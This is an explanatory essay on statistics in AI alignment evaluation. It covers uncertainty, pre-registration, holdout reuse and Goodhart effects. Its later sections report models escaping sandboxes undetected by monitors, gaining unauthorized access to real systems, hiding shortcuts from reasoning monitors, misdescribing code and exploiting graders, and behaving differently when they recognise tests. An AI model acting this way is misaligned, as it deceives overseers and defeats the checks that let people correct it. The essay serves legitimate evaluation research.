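Practice seems to lag behind the checklist, although the evidence is mostly impressions. Miller wrote in 2024 that error bars were "noticeably absent" from question-and-answer tests, and Chandrahas wrote in 2026 that most authors still omitted them, but neither counted papers. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) and called for more robust probabilistic metrics.

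Some researchers think requests to report uncertainty do harm. A commenter on Jessica Hullman's 2025 post predicted that progress would stop if significance testing took hold. The commenter also asked why anyone would test whether two models perform exactly the same when we already know they differ. That is a good objection to significance tests, but not to intervals, which estimate the size of the difference.

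The related reply that large effects need no test is right about sampling error, since about 20 prompts are enough to confirm a true win rate of 80%. But a large gap can have other explanations that an error bar can't rule out, such as poor tuning, which may explain DRPO's 98.5% win rate against IPO. Many differences between alignment methods are also only a few points once researchers have tuned each method fairly.

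### Repeating the training

Repeated training runs are the hardest request to satisfy, because each run takes far more compute than testing another thousand prompts. Li's study of 20 DPO variants gives a rough idea of how much results can vary between runs. With five runs each, the best variant beat plain DPO by 4 points, a difference that was significant on an ordinary test but not after correction for 19 comparisons. If Li used a standard t-test and both methods varied equally from run to run, the standard deviation between runs must have been between about 1.5 and 2.7 points.

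If scores from repeated runs of the same method have a standard deviation of 2 points, which is plausible, two runs would differ by more than 3 points 29% of the time. A 3-point lead from one run of each method is therefore weak evidence. The 2-point figure comes from a small model and a test with right answers, and win rates on open-ended prompts may vary more or less.

When training varies this much, adding prompts soon stops helping. Suppose A's true win rate over B varies with a standard deviation of 3 points from one pair of training runs to another. With $k$ pairs of runs and $n$ comparisons in total, spread evenly over different prompts, the standard error near 50% is

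$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.03^2}{k}+\frac{0.25}{n}}$$

| Pairs of runs | Comparisons in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.4 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 3.0 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 2.1 points |

Five pairs of runs with 200 prompts each are much more informative than one pair with 10,000. With a single pair, researchers can't estimate how much results vary between pairs. If they have to estimate this from the five pairs, they should multiply the standard error by about 2.8 instead of 1.96, which gives a margin of almost 6 points.

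Cost is a good excuse for not repeating a training run when a company is training its largest model, but a weaker one when a paper introduces a method on a model with a billion parameters. Li ran each of 20 variants five times. Researchers who can afford only one run per method can still honestly report how the two models they trained compare, and leave open whether the methods would rank the same way if the models were trained again.

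Claims about methods in general also depend on the base model, and papers rarely use more than a few. A standard error across three base models is of little use, because nobody chooses base models at random and three results give a poor estimate of the spread. Reporting each result separately is more informative. Even if method A beats method B on all three, the evidence is modest, because this would happen one time in eight if each method were equally likely to come out ahead on any given base model.

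## Choosing the analysis in advance or competing on a shared test

An interval describes the uncertainty of one result, but researchers often produce many results and publish one. Suppose a team tries 20 variants of a training method and none of them does anything useful, so each has a true win rate of 50% against the baseline. The team tests every variant on its own set of 500 prompts, which gives each measured win rate a standard error of 2.24 points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant will show an average win rate of

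$$50\%+1.87\times2.24\%=54.2\%$$

There is a 40% chance that at least one variant will beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin. A reader who sees only that variant, with its ordinary 95% interval, cannot detect the problem.

| Useless variants | Prompts for each | Average win rate of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 50.0% |
| 5 | 500 | 52.6% |
| 20 | 500 | 54.2% |
| 100 | 500 | 55.6% |
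| 20 | 5,000 | 51.3% |

If the team says how many variants it tried, a reader can correct for them by requiring a win rate of 56.8% instead of 54.4% before calling the best one significant. This protects against luck, but a variant with a true win rate of 55% would pass only about one time in five. Testing the winner again on 500 new prompts is often better, because a useless variant falls back to 50% on average and the retest adds only 5% to the 10,000 prompts the team has already used.

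Selection can happen even when a team runs only one analysis. The team might notice that A refuses many questions and only then decide to leave refusals out of the win rate. It would have run a different analysis if the data had looked different. Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths, and it affects researchers who don't intend to cheat.

Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, give an example from research on how far posts spread on social media. A model can be right almost 100% of the time about whether a post will get at least ten re-posts, because few posts do, but the same kind of model explains only about 35% of the variation in the number of re-posts. A researcher who tried both analyses could publish only the more impressive result without misusing the test data.

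### The same errors in psychology and machine learning

Psychologists saw the effects of selection in 2015, when a large collaboration repeated published psychology experiments. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, but only 36% of the repetitions did, and their effects were about half as large. *The worst of both worlds*, by Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, compares the errors behind this replication crisis with those in machine learning.

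| Stage | Experimental psychology | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Small samples, noisy measurements, participants who don't represent the population | Datasets too large to inspect, wrong labels, groups with too few examples |
| Model | Assuming that an effect is the same for everyone | Assuming that future data will resemble the training data |
| Selection | Changing the analysis until the result is significant | Changing settings, metrics or baselines until the new method beats the best published score |
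| Reporting | Claims about people in general, no mention of other analyses | Claims of human-like ability, no mention of how many models the team trained |

The two fields select for different things, but researchers in both have a reason to keep adjusting until they get a publishable result. Hullman and colleagues also argue that both fields accept claims that can't be refuted. A psychologist may predict only that an effect will be positive, which leaves many ways to be right. A machine learning paper may report that a model reached some accuracy on one dataset. New data can't contradict this, because the dataset's builders rarely defined the population it came from. For example, "A won 54% of comparisons on these 500 prompts" stays true even if A loses on every other set of prompts.

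The paper's title refers to what happens if each field borrows the other's procedures without considering their limitations, and researchers then trust a result because it comes with a significance test or a train-test split. Hullman and colleagues think machine learning has one advantage, because its researchers admire people who redefine a problem to fix a weakness.

### Committing to a plan

The statistical remedy for selection is pre-registration. Before they see results, researchers publish a dated plan that states their hypotheses, what data they will use and how they will analyze it. The team with 20 variants could register one, which would then average 50% in the test, or register all 20 and promise to report every result. Medical researchers have pre-registered studies for decades, and the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000, now lists more than half a million. Psychologists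 adopted the practice later, mostly in response to their field's replication crisis.

A registered report goes further, because reviewers assess the plan and the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the outcome. This also addresses selection across teams, which no single team can prevent. If 20 teams each test one useless method and only the luckiest gets published, the literature again shows a win rate of 54%, even though every team was honest. Pre-registration leaves a record of the other 19 studies, and registered reports get them published.

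Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points to early evidence that preregistration works in psychology, where preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, which is what less selection would produce. But Hofman and colleagues warn that the researchers who preregister may be the ones who were already careful, so the comparison can't show how much preregistration itself contributes.

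Pre-registration also can't fix a weak study. As Hullman and colleagues point out, openness doesn't make a result replicable when the noise is much larger than the effect. A team could register a plan to detect a true win rate of 51% with 200 prompts, follow it exactly, and learn almost nothing.

### Why a holdout wears out

The machine learning remedy is the common task, in which a holdout (data kept out of training) determines the ranking. The holdout's guarantee comes from a standard inequality. If $\widehat s$ is a model's score on $n$ holdout examples, $s$ is its true score, and nobody used the holdout in building the model, then

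$$P\big(|\widehat s-s|>t\big)\le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

With $m$ models that were all final before anyone saw the holdout, every score will be within $t$ of the truth, with probability at least $1-\beta$, if

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2m/\beta)}{2t^2}$$

To keep the error to at most 2 points with 95% confidence, testing 1,000 models takes about 13,200 examples. Testing a million models takes about 21,900, only 65% more.

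This changes when researchers look at a score and then alter the model. Suppose the right answers to a holdout of 10,000 yes-or-no questions are coin flips. If a contestant submits 1,000 sets of random guesses, the best will score about 51.6%. But the contestant can also reverse every set that scored below 50% and take a majority vote of all 1,000 sets, which will score about 60%. The vote would still score only about 50% on new questions, because the contestant has learned only the quirks of that holdout.

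Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* that ordinary behavior can have the same effect. They simulated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 attributes and a label, all of it noise. An imaginary analyst picked the attributes most strongly correlated with the label, kept those whose correlation in the holdout had the same sign and was large enough, and combined them into a classifier. With 500 attributes, the classifier was right more than 63% of the time on both sets, but only half the time on fresh data.

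When analysts get exact scores from a holdout and choose each question after seeing the last answer, the number of examples they need can grow in proportion to the number of questions, which is no better than collecting new data for each one. Statisticians therefore recommend using a holdout only once.

### A holdout that gives away less

Dwork and colleagues found a way around this by borrowing from research on privacy. An algorithm is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if changing any one example multiplies the probability of any output by at most $e^\varepsilon$. It was designed to protect the people in a database, but it also limits how far an analyst can adapt to the quirks of a sample. If the analyst can learn about the holdout only through such an algorithm, the models that the analyst builds depend very little on any single example. Dwork and colleagues prove that the score of a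 model chosen this way then satisfies

$$P\big(|\widehat s-s|>\varepsilon\big)\le 6e^{-\varepsilon^2n}$$

Their practical version, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the holdout. For every model, it does the following:

1. It calculates the score on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds random noise, it returns the training score.
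3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with some noise added and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is 4 points. If a variant wins 58% of comparisons on the development prompts and 56% on the holdout, the team will usually see the 58% it already knew. If the variant wins only 50% on the holdout, the team will see a number near 50% and use up one unit of its budget. In the pure noise simulation, Thresholdout stopped the analyst from overfitting. When Dwork and colleagues weakly linked 20 of the attributes to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

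*The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015), a plain-language account by one of the method's inventors, explains that the number of times a holdout can be used grows roughly as the square of its size. With Thresholdout, this limit applies only to the times when the analyst has overfitted, and the total number of questions can be exponentially larger. Hardt considers pre-registration too restrictive for modern data analysis and calls attempts to limit what analysts do "ill-fated". *The Generic Holdout* also offers a substitute for pre-registration. The paper calls expecting a holdout to reveal how well a hypothesis fits a fallacy, and its method gives the analyst much less information than that.

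These methods need more data than most alignment tests have. With 10,000 examples and a margin of 4 points, the privacy bound puts the chance of a larger error below one in a million. With 500 examples the bound is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. Someone must also keep the holdout secret. A developer could do this with its own prompts, but anyone can download the AlpacaEval or MT-Bench prompts, so no algorithm can control what people learn from them.

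### What happened on Kaggle

By the time this theory appeared, competitors had been reusing test sets for years, and the question was how much damage this had done. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, including Hardt and Recht, looked for such damage in 120 competitions on Kaggle, the largest contest platform.

Kaggle divides each test set into two parts without telling contestants which examples are in each. During the competition, contestants see their scores on the public part and can adapt to it as often as they like. Their scores on the private part determine the winner and stay hidden until the end. If contestants had overfitted to the public part, their public scores would be higher than their private ones.

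"A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" found very little overfitting to the public test data in Kaggle competitions. Competitors see their scores on the public part of the test set during the competition, and their scores on the private part decide the final ranking. In the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions, one of which had 35,247, public and private scores rose together. Even among the top 10% of submissions, the two differed by at most about one percentage point, and in one competition the private scores were higher. Across all 34 competitions scored by accuracy, most average differences were within 2 points and were negative about as often as positive. Five competitions had larger gaps. One had not split its test set at random, another had data from only seven people, and the other three had a public or private part with about 200 examples or fewer.

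Roelofs and colleagues found some signs of overfitting. Gaps too large to be explained by chance were more common than expected, especially among the best submissions. But the effects were small, and the researchers question whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes machine learning more reliable at all. They suspect that differences between test data and real data are a bigger problem.

The theory describes the worst case, and contestants who want to win on the private part have no reason to behave like the one who used random guesses. Their models also tend to resemble one another. If the measured win rates of the 20 useless variants had a correlation of 0.9, because the variants gave similar answers to the same prompts, the highest would average 51.3% instead of 54.2%. This similarity probably explains part of why reused test sets have remained reliable, and the same effect should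 occur with alignment methods that differ only slightly.

The Kaggle results are less reassuring for alignment in other ways. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum, but AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench each have fewer than 1,000. A one-point error matters when two well-tuned alignment methods differ by 2 points, though it hardly matters when contestants' scores are far apart. Kaggle also scored these competitions against fixed answers, so contestants couldn't gain by appealing to a judge's biases.

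### Rankings that replicate and scores that don't

Hardt went on to study why benchmarks had worked. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he writes that statisticians wanted test sets locked in a vault, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet. More than 15,000 papers have reported results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. Popular models still rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on the much larger ImageNet, although the theory implies that so much reuse should have ruined the test set.

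Researchers then built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web pictures that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as they could make it. They trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the models again ranked in the same order. Their accuracies differed from those on ImageNet, as they had when researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test. Hardt concludes that rankings rather than scores are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

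Hardt's finding seems to contradict Hullman and colleagues, who write that the original claims no longer held when researchers collected new samples. They differ mostly in what they count as the claim. A claim that a model is right 90% of the time will probably fail on a new test set, but a claim that it is better than an earlier model will probably hold. "A aligns a model better than B" is a claim about ranking, so Hardt's finding suggests that it would hold too, provided that the finding extends from image recognition to language models.

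Hardt gives three reasons why it may not. One is that language models learn from much of the internet, and nobody outside the developer knows how much of that text resembles the test. A worse model may rank higher because it happened to train on more text like the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, trace contradictory rankings to this difference in training. To correct for it, they propose training every model on the same data for the task before testing it.

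When researchers apply methods A and B to the same starting model, the problem is smaller because the resulting models share their earlier training. It returns if A's preference data resemble the benchmark and B's don't. The remedy, training both models on relevant examples before the test, suits alignment less well than it suits skills. If researchers trained both models on examples of honest disagreement before a sycophancy test, they would learn which model picks up the habit more easily, but a user wants to know how each behaves as released.

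Another reason is that language models perform many tasks, and a benchmark has to combine the results into one ranking. The mathematics of voting shows that no method of combining them is perfect. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can change the order of the leading ones. The invented example below shows how this can happen when models are ranked by their average place.

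| Task | Order with A and B | Order after adding C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| Honesty | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| Refusing dangerous requests | B, A | B, C, D, A |
| Average place of A | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| Average place of B | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Method A leads until methods C and D enter the comparison, and then method B leads, although neither A nor B has changed. Researchers who compare two methods can avoid this reversal by reporting the results for each task separately.

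Hardt's remaining reason is that models are becoming as good as the people and programs that judge them. Dorner and colleagues proved that an LLM judge can then, at best, halve the number of human labels needed.

### Trials of pre-registration in machine learning

Some machine learning researchers have tried preregistration, the statisticians' remedy. After a small trial in computer vision in 2019, organizers ran workshops at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021. In *The pre-registration workshop*, announcing the second, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues complain that the field rewards researchers for beating the best score and lets negative results disappear, so other groups waste time repeating the same experiments. Authors submitted papers without experimental results, reviewers judged the reasoning and the experimental design, and authors ran the experiments after acceptance.

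The organizers called the 2020 pilot successful and said that several people had asked for another, but the format didn't spread to the main conferences. *Reproducibility (2025)*, a paper on AI governance, reports that AI venues still don't require pre-registration and says that venues and reviewers would have to agree to a mandate. Hofman and colleagues think the workshops chose the harder version of pre-registration. The workshops ran registered reports, which need qualified reviewers for every plan, while ordinary pre-registration needs only a dated document.

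Hofman and colleagues designed a lighter procedure in which researchers fill out two forms. Before training any model, they use the first form to record the question, the outcome they want to predict, how they will divide the data, the measure of success and the baselines. They can then try as many models as they like. Before opening the test set, they use the second form to describe the final model, say whether they have already seen the test data, and list any changes to the first form.

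Researchers watched six doctoral students each spend 90 minutes using forms meant to prevent reuse of the test data. The task was to predict depression in teenagers from a survey with 24 possible predictors and 12 possible outcomes. Several students had to be reminded to commit to a choice, and the researchers thought some would otherwise have tried several versions of the problem and kept the one that worked best. Five of the six saw benefits in the forms. But when students who had just filled them in were asked what they would do if the test result were disappointing, three described steps that involved going back to the test data, such as changing the settings and testing again.

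Six students in one department can't show how common the habit is, and they only described what they would do. Still, their answers suggest that people don't learn from a form alone why a test set should be used only once. The students' main objections were the extra time, the loss of creativity and the difficulty of choosing a good metric before seeing any results.

At the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Vaccaro made the most recent case for pre-registration, which concerns experiments that treat AI agents as participants, for instance to see whether they share human biases. These experiments leave many choices open, as experiments on people do, but are cheap enough that a researcher can try hundreds of prompts, models and scoring rules in an afternoon. Experiments on people are too expensive to repeat endlessly, and standard benchmarks, though also cheap to repeat, leave fewer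 choices open.

To show the effect, Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between anchor and answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 versions of the experiment. The results ranged from below 0 to above 1 on a scale where people usually score between 0.3 and 0.6. A researcher could pick three models from different families that all show human-like anchoring and present them as a check on robustness.

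That wide range shows that "language models anchor like people" isn't a well-defined claim until someone specifies which models and questions it covers. It doesn't prove that any one result is unreliable, because anchoring may really differ across the nine models and five questions.

Researchers using Vaccaro's template must give the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the settings, the rule for refusals and, if a model does the scoring, its version and instructions. They must also say how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. If they plan to check robustness, they list all the versions in advance and report every one. Many alignment tests resemble the experiments this template covers. Training A and B is expensive, but once both exist, researchers can easily try another judge or reword its instructions.

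### A registry for AI safety experiments

*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a post from a training program for safety researchers, considered a registry linked to a journal that would guarantee publication regardless of the result. The registry would save researchers from repeating failed ideas, and automated researchers might one day learn from thousands of negative results that no person has time to read.

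The post lists more problems than benefits for the registry. A failed experiment is weak evidence unless a competent person ran it, so entries would need review by people who have better uses for their time. Companies would keep some of their work private. Some results could be dangerous to publish, and leaving them out might create visible gaps that help others find them. The post concludes that the registry is probably not worthwhile, and suggests instead small grants for writing up negative results and public encouragement from well-known researchers.

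Its own author thus gave little reason to build it, and apparently nobody did. In 2026 Vaccaro still directed researchers to general registries such as the Open Science Framework's, which has hosted more than 100,000 plans from all fields.

### The case against registered reports

Gundersen, a computer scientist at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, searched for registered reports on AI and found none. More than 250 journals in other fields accepted them, but none of the top twenty AI journals did, although eighteen of the twenty encouraged authors to share code and data. He tried to work out why and could not make a general case against registered reports, though he accepts that they don't suit all research.

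The most practical objection to registered reports is that they are slow. Reviewers have to approve the plan before the experiment starts, and a team with a new idea may lose the credit for it while waiting. Conferences, where most AI research appears, have one deadline and one round of review, with no obvious place for a paper whose results come later. Gundersen proposes leaving registered reports to journals and using them for claims that need high confidence. That is sensible, but it would leave out most papers that introduce alignment methods, since few of them begin in journals. Ordinary pre-registration avoids the delay because nobody has to approve the plan.

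Others worry that pre-registration will discourage exploration, which has led to some important findings that nobody was looking for. Vaccaro replies that researchers can still explore and publish what they find, as long as they label it as exploratory. A surprising result is then more convincing if a registered study confirms it. This answer is fair if reviewers treat exploratory work with respect. If they reject it, researchers will have a reason to hide their exploration, which pre-registration was meant to prevent.

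A dishonest team can also run the experiment first and register the plan afterwards. This is much easier with a language model than with a clinical trial, which needs patients and a hospital. Researchers who use Vaccaro's template declare that they haven't collected data yet and describe their earlier tests, but nobody can check what they ran on their own computers. A stronger safeguard is to test on prompts that somebody else writes after the plan is registered, since those can't have influenced it.

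The objection to pre-registration most typical of machine learning is that replication is cheap. Vaccaro quotes economists who doubt that pre-registration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She answers that low cost makes selection easier, and that shared code reproduces only the published version, not the ones the researchers abandoned. Reviewers with a deadline are also unlikely to look for the abandoned versions.

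Her answer is right about shared code but underrates shared models. If the team with 20 useless variants releases the winner, anyone can test it on 500 new prompts and will probably find a win rate near 50%. That would show the original result was luck, even to someone who knew nothing about the other 19 variants. But somebody has to run the test, and if the claim is about the method and not just the released model, that person also has to train both models again, which costs far more than a dollar.

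## Going from a test result to behaviour in use

When a win rate holds up on 500 new prompts, the developer knows roughly how the model does on prompts of that kind, but users will write other kinds. External validity is how far a result holds outside the conditions of the test. For an alignment test, it depends on whether the test prompts resemble the ones people will write, whether those people behave like the users in the test, and whether the model responds the same way when nobody is testing it.

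A test result predicts behaviour in use only if real users act like the test's users and the model acts as it does in the test. If a scripted user objects once to each correct answer and the model gives in 10% of the time, a real user who objects five times would end up with a wrong answer 41% of the time, assuming each objection has the same independent chance of working. The condition about the model used to need no checking, because an image classifier cannot detect that a photograph comes from a test set. Recent language models often recognize a test, and some then behave differently.

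### Reweighting a benchmark to match real use

Statisticians begin with a sampling frame, a list of the cases from which they draw a sample. For a chatbot, this could be the log of last month's conversations. A developer who draws 1,000 prompts from the log at random can estimate the month's failure rate with an ordinary margin of error. But the log leaves out conversations that some business customers don't let the developer keep, and next month's users may ask for things nobody tried with the old model.

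More often, researchers have a benchmark whose prompts came from somewhere else. They can still estimate the failure rate in use by reweighting the results:

$$\widehat q_{\text{use}}(M)=\sum_g w_g\,\widehat q_g(M)$$

As before, $w_g$ is a group's share of real use, but $\widehat q_g(M)$ is now the failure rate on the benchmark's prompts for that group. In the invented sycophancy example, a benchmark with equal numbers of factual questions, requests for advice and health questions would give overall failure rates of 20% for A and 25% for B. But advice makes up 60% of real use, and after reweighting the rates are 23% for A and 19% for B.

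The formula assumes that within each group, a model fails as often on users' prompts as on the benchmark's. Stating this assumption lets readers work out how wrong it would have to be to change the conclusion. B keeps its lead unless its failure rate is about 7 points higher on real requests for advice than on the benchmark's. That could easily happen, since real requests tend to be longer and more personal. Weighting also can't make up for kinds of conversation that the benchmark lacks, which is the coverage problem again.

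### Varied tests and monitoring after release

Machine learning researchers mostly test under as many conditions as they can, without defining a sampling frame. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers tests of dangerous capabilities, attempts to get around the model's safeguards, testing by outside groups, and monitoring after launch. The best argument for this approach is that the worst failures may not have happened yet, so they wouldn't be in any logs. A tester who is trying to break a model can find failures that a random sample of 1,000 conversations would almost certainly miss. But these tests don't give a failure rate for real use, because nobody knows how often users will create the same conditions.

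Monitoring helps because some failures appear only in use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before deploying its Mythos Preview model more widely inside the company. The most concerning behavior still appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. The institute concludes that developers should keep testing before deployment but rely mainly on gradual release and live monitoring.

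But monitors miss some failures, so a developer who counts alarms needs to know what share of failures sets one off. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report, describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what an AI agent can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of runs, which the 45% excludes, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex steps.

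### What a thousand clean trials rule out

Suppose a model gives no dangerous answers in 1,000 trials. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{1000}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{1000}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/1000}\approx\frac{3}{1000}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the bound is about $3/n$ for any large number $n$ of clean trials.

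| Clean trials | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A model with this bound may fail 3,000 times in a million uses or never fail, and the test can't distinguish between the two. If an LLM judge grades the answers and misses half of the dangerous ones, every bound in the table doubles.

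Comparing two methods takes even more data. In the earlier example, one model encouraged users to stop taking a needed medicine in 3 of every 10,000 conversations, and the other did so in 1 of every 10,000. Researchers would need about 78,000 conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent draws from the conversations users will have. If the 1,000 trials are 100 requests, each worded ten ways, and the model responds the same way to every wording of a request, the bound is 3% instead of 0.3%. Rare failures are especially likely to cluster like this, because they often share a cause.

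In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes scanning about 481 million transcripts from its own records for cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found four incidents, all already known to Anthropic, so the average rate is below one in 100 million. However, all four came from cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The tests described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet.

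The average therefore gives almost no information about the next test with a real internet connection. AISI deliberately allowed internet access in its own cybersecurity tests of Mythos 5, an earlier model. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after the incidents.

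Adversarial users break the independence assumption on purpose. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts on a model with a failure rate of 0.3% has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, by the same equation that gave the bound. Attackers also learn from each attempt, so they usually need fewer. Once a prompt works, they reuse it and share it. If 0.5% of a million conversations use a prompt that works 80% of the time, the model produces 4,000 dangerous answers, even if it is safe in all the other conversations. For this kind of risk, it is more useful to know how long a skilled attacker needs to find a working prompt, which adversarial testing measures better than random sampling does.

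### How optimizing a measure weakens it

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. For example, suppose the quality of ordinary responses averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a reward model scores each one at its true quality. One response in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model and scores 5, although its true quality is −5. A system generates several responses and returns the one with the highest score.

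| Candidates | Average score of the chosen response | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | −2.0 |

With 10 candidates, the score is a very good guide to quality. With 1,000, at least one candidate exploits the flaw 63% of the time, and the system then always picks it. A developer who looked only at the score would see steady improvement down the table. Training a policy against a reward model is also a form of selection, and the penalty for moving away from the reference policy limits it.

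The same thing can happen to a measure that people use for monitoring. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

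The number of openly discussed shortcuts was a fair guide to the total before the penalty, but afterwards it exaggerated the improvement. If both percentages are shares of all the shortcuts taken, for every 1,000 shortcuts before the penalty there were about 545 after it. That is a fall of 46%, compared with 61% for the openly discussed ones. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from 112 to about 198. If the percentages are shares of tasks instead, the total may not have fallen at all. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

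A result from November 2026 suggests that tests for cheating may be weakening in a similar way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 on a set of honeypots, coding tasks that tempt a model to cheat. It cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. peralice at first took these cases for grading errors, but then found that the model had misdescribed its solutions, giving numbers slightly different from those in its code.

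Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task that had unintended, exploitable flaws. After a couple of days' work, peralice tentatively concluded that Fable lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, and has improved mainly on honeypots it can distinguish from other tasks. A developer who chose between methods by their honeypot scores would have overestimated the improvement, though this doesn't show that Anthropic trained the model on such tests.

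### When a model recognizes the test

Anthropic's largest published test of sandbox escapes shows how hard it is to interpret an improvement. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside the sandbox that would help them finish. The test covered more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 kinds of sandbox, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). It distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without reasonable authorization.

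The result depends heavily on which of these measures is used. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21 to 32% of scenarios, but used outside resources without reasonable authorization in only 0.6 to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) appears to use the measure between these two. It reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

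If each model faced 1,700 scenarios once, those rates correspond to about 53, 56 and 663 cases. The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, even before allowing for scenarios that share a sandbox, so the two are practically tied. The drop from 39% is too large to be due to chance, but it could come from better training or from the models getting better at recognising tests.

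In the pre-release tests that AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases whether it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that considers this may not conclude that it is being tested, and even if it does, it may behave as usual. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a more direct measure of the effect on behaviour. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for signs that test awareness had shaped a concrete choice, and found strong signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

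This is an identification problem like those with preference data. Let $t$ be the share of runs in which a model treats the situation as a test, $r_1$ its failure rate in those runs and $r_0$ its rate in the rest. The observed rate is

$$t\,r_1+(1-t)\,r_0$$

Suppose one model fails 2% of the time when it classifies its situation as a test and 30% of the time otherwise. If it classifies 96% of test runs as tests, its measured failure rate is 3.1%. In real use, where it does so only 10% of the time, its failure rate is 27%. A second model fails 3.1% of the time however it classifies the situation. Both models get the same test result, and running more scenarios of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them.

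Looking only at runs in which the model doesn't suspect a test is of limited help. If a model passes 1,000 trials without a failure but suspects a test in 960 of them, the other 40 give an upper bound of about 7% on its failure rate, compared with 0.3% for all 1,000. Those 40 may also be the shortest or easiest trials, so even the 7% bound may not apply to unsuspecting runs in real use.

### Experiments on what the model believes

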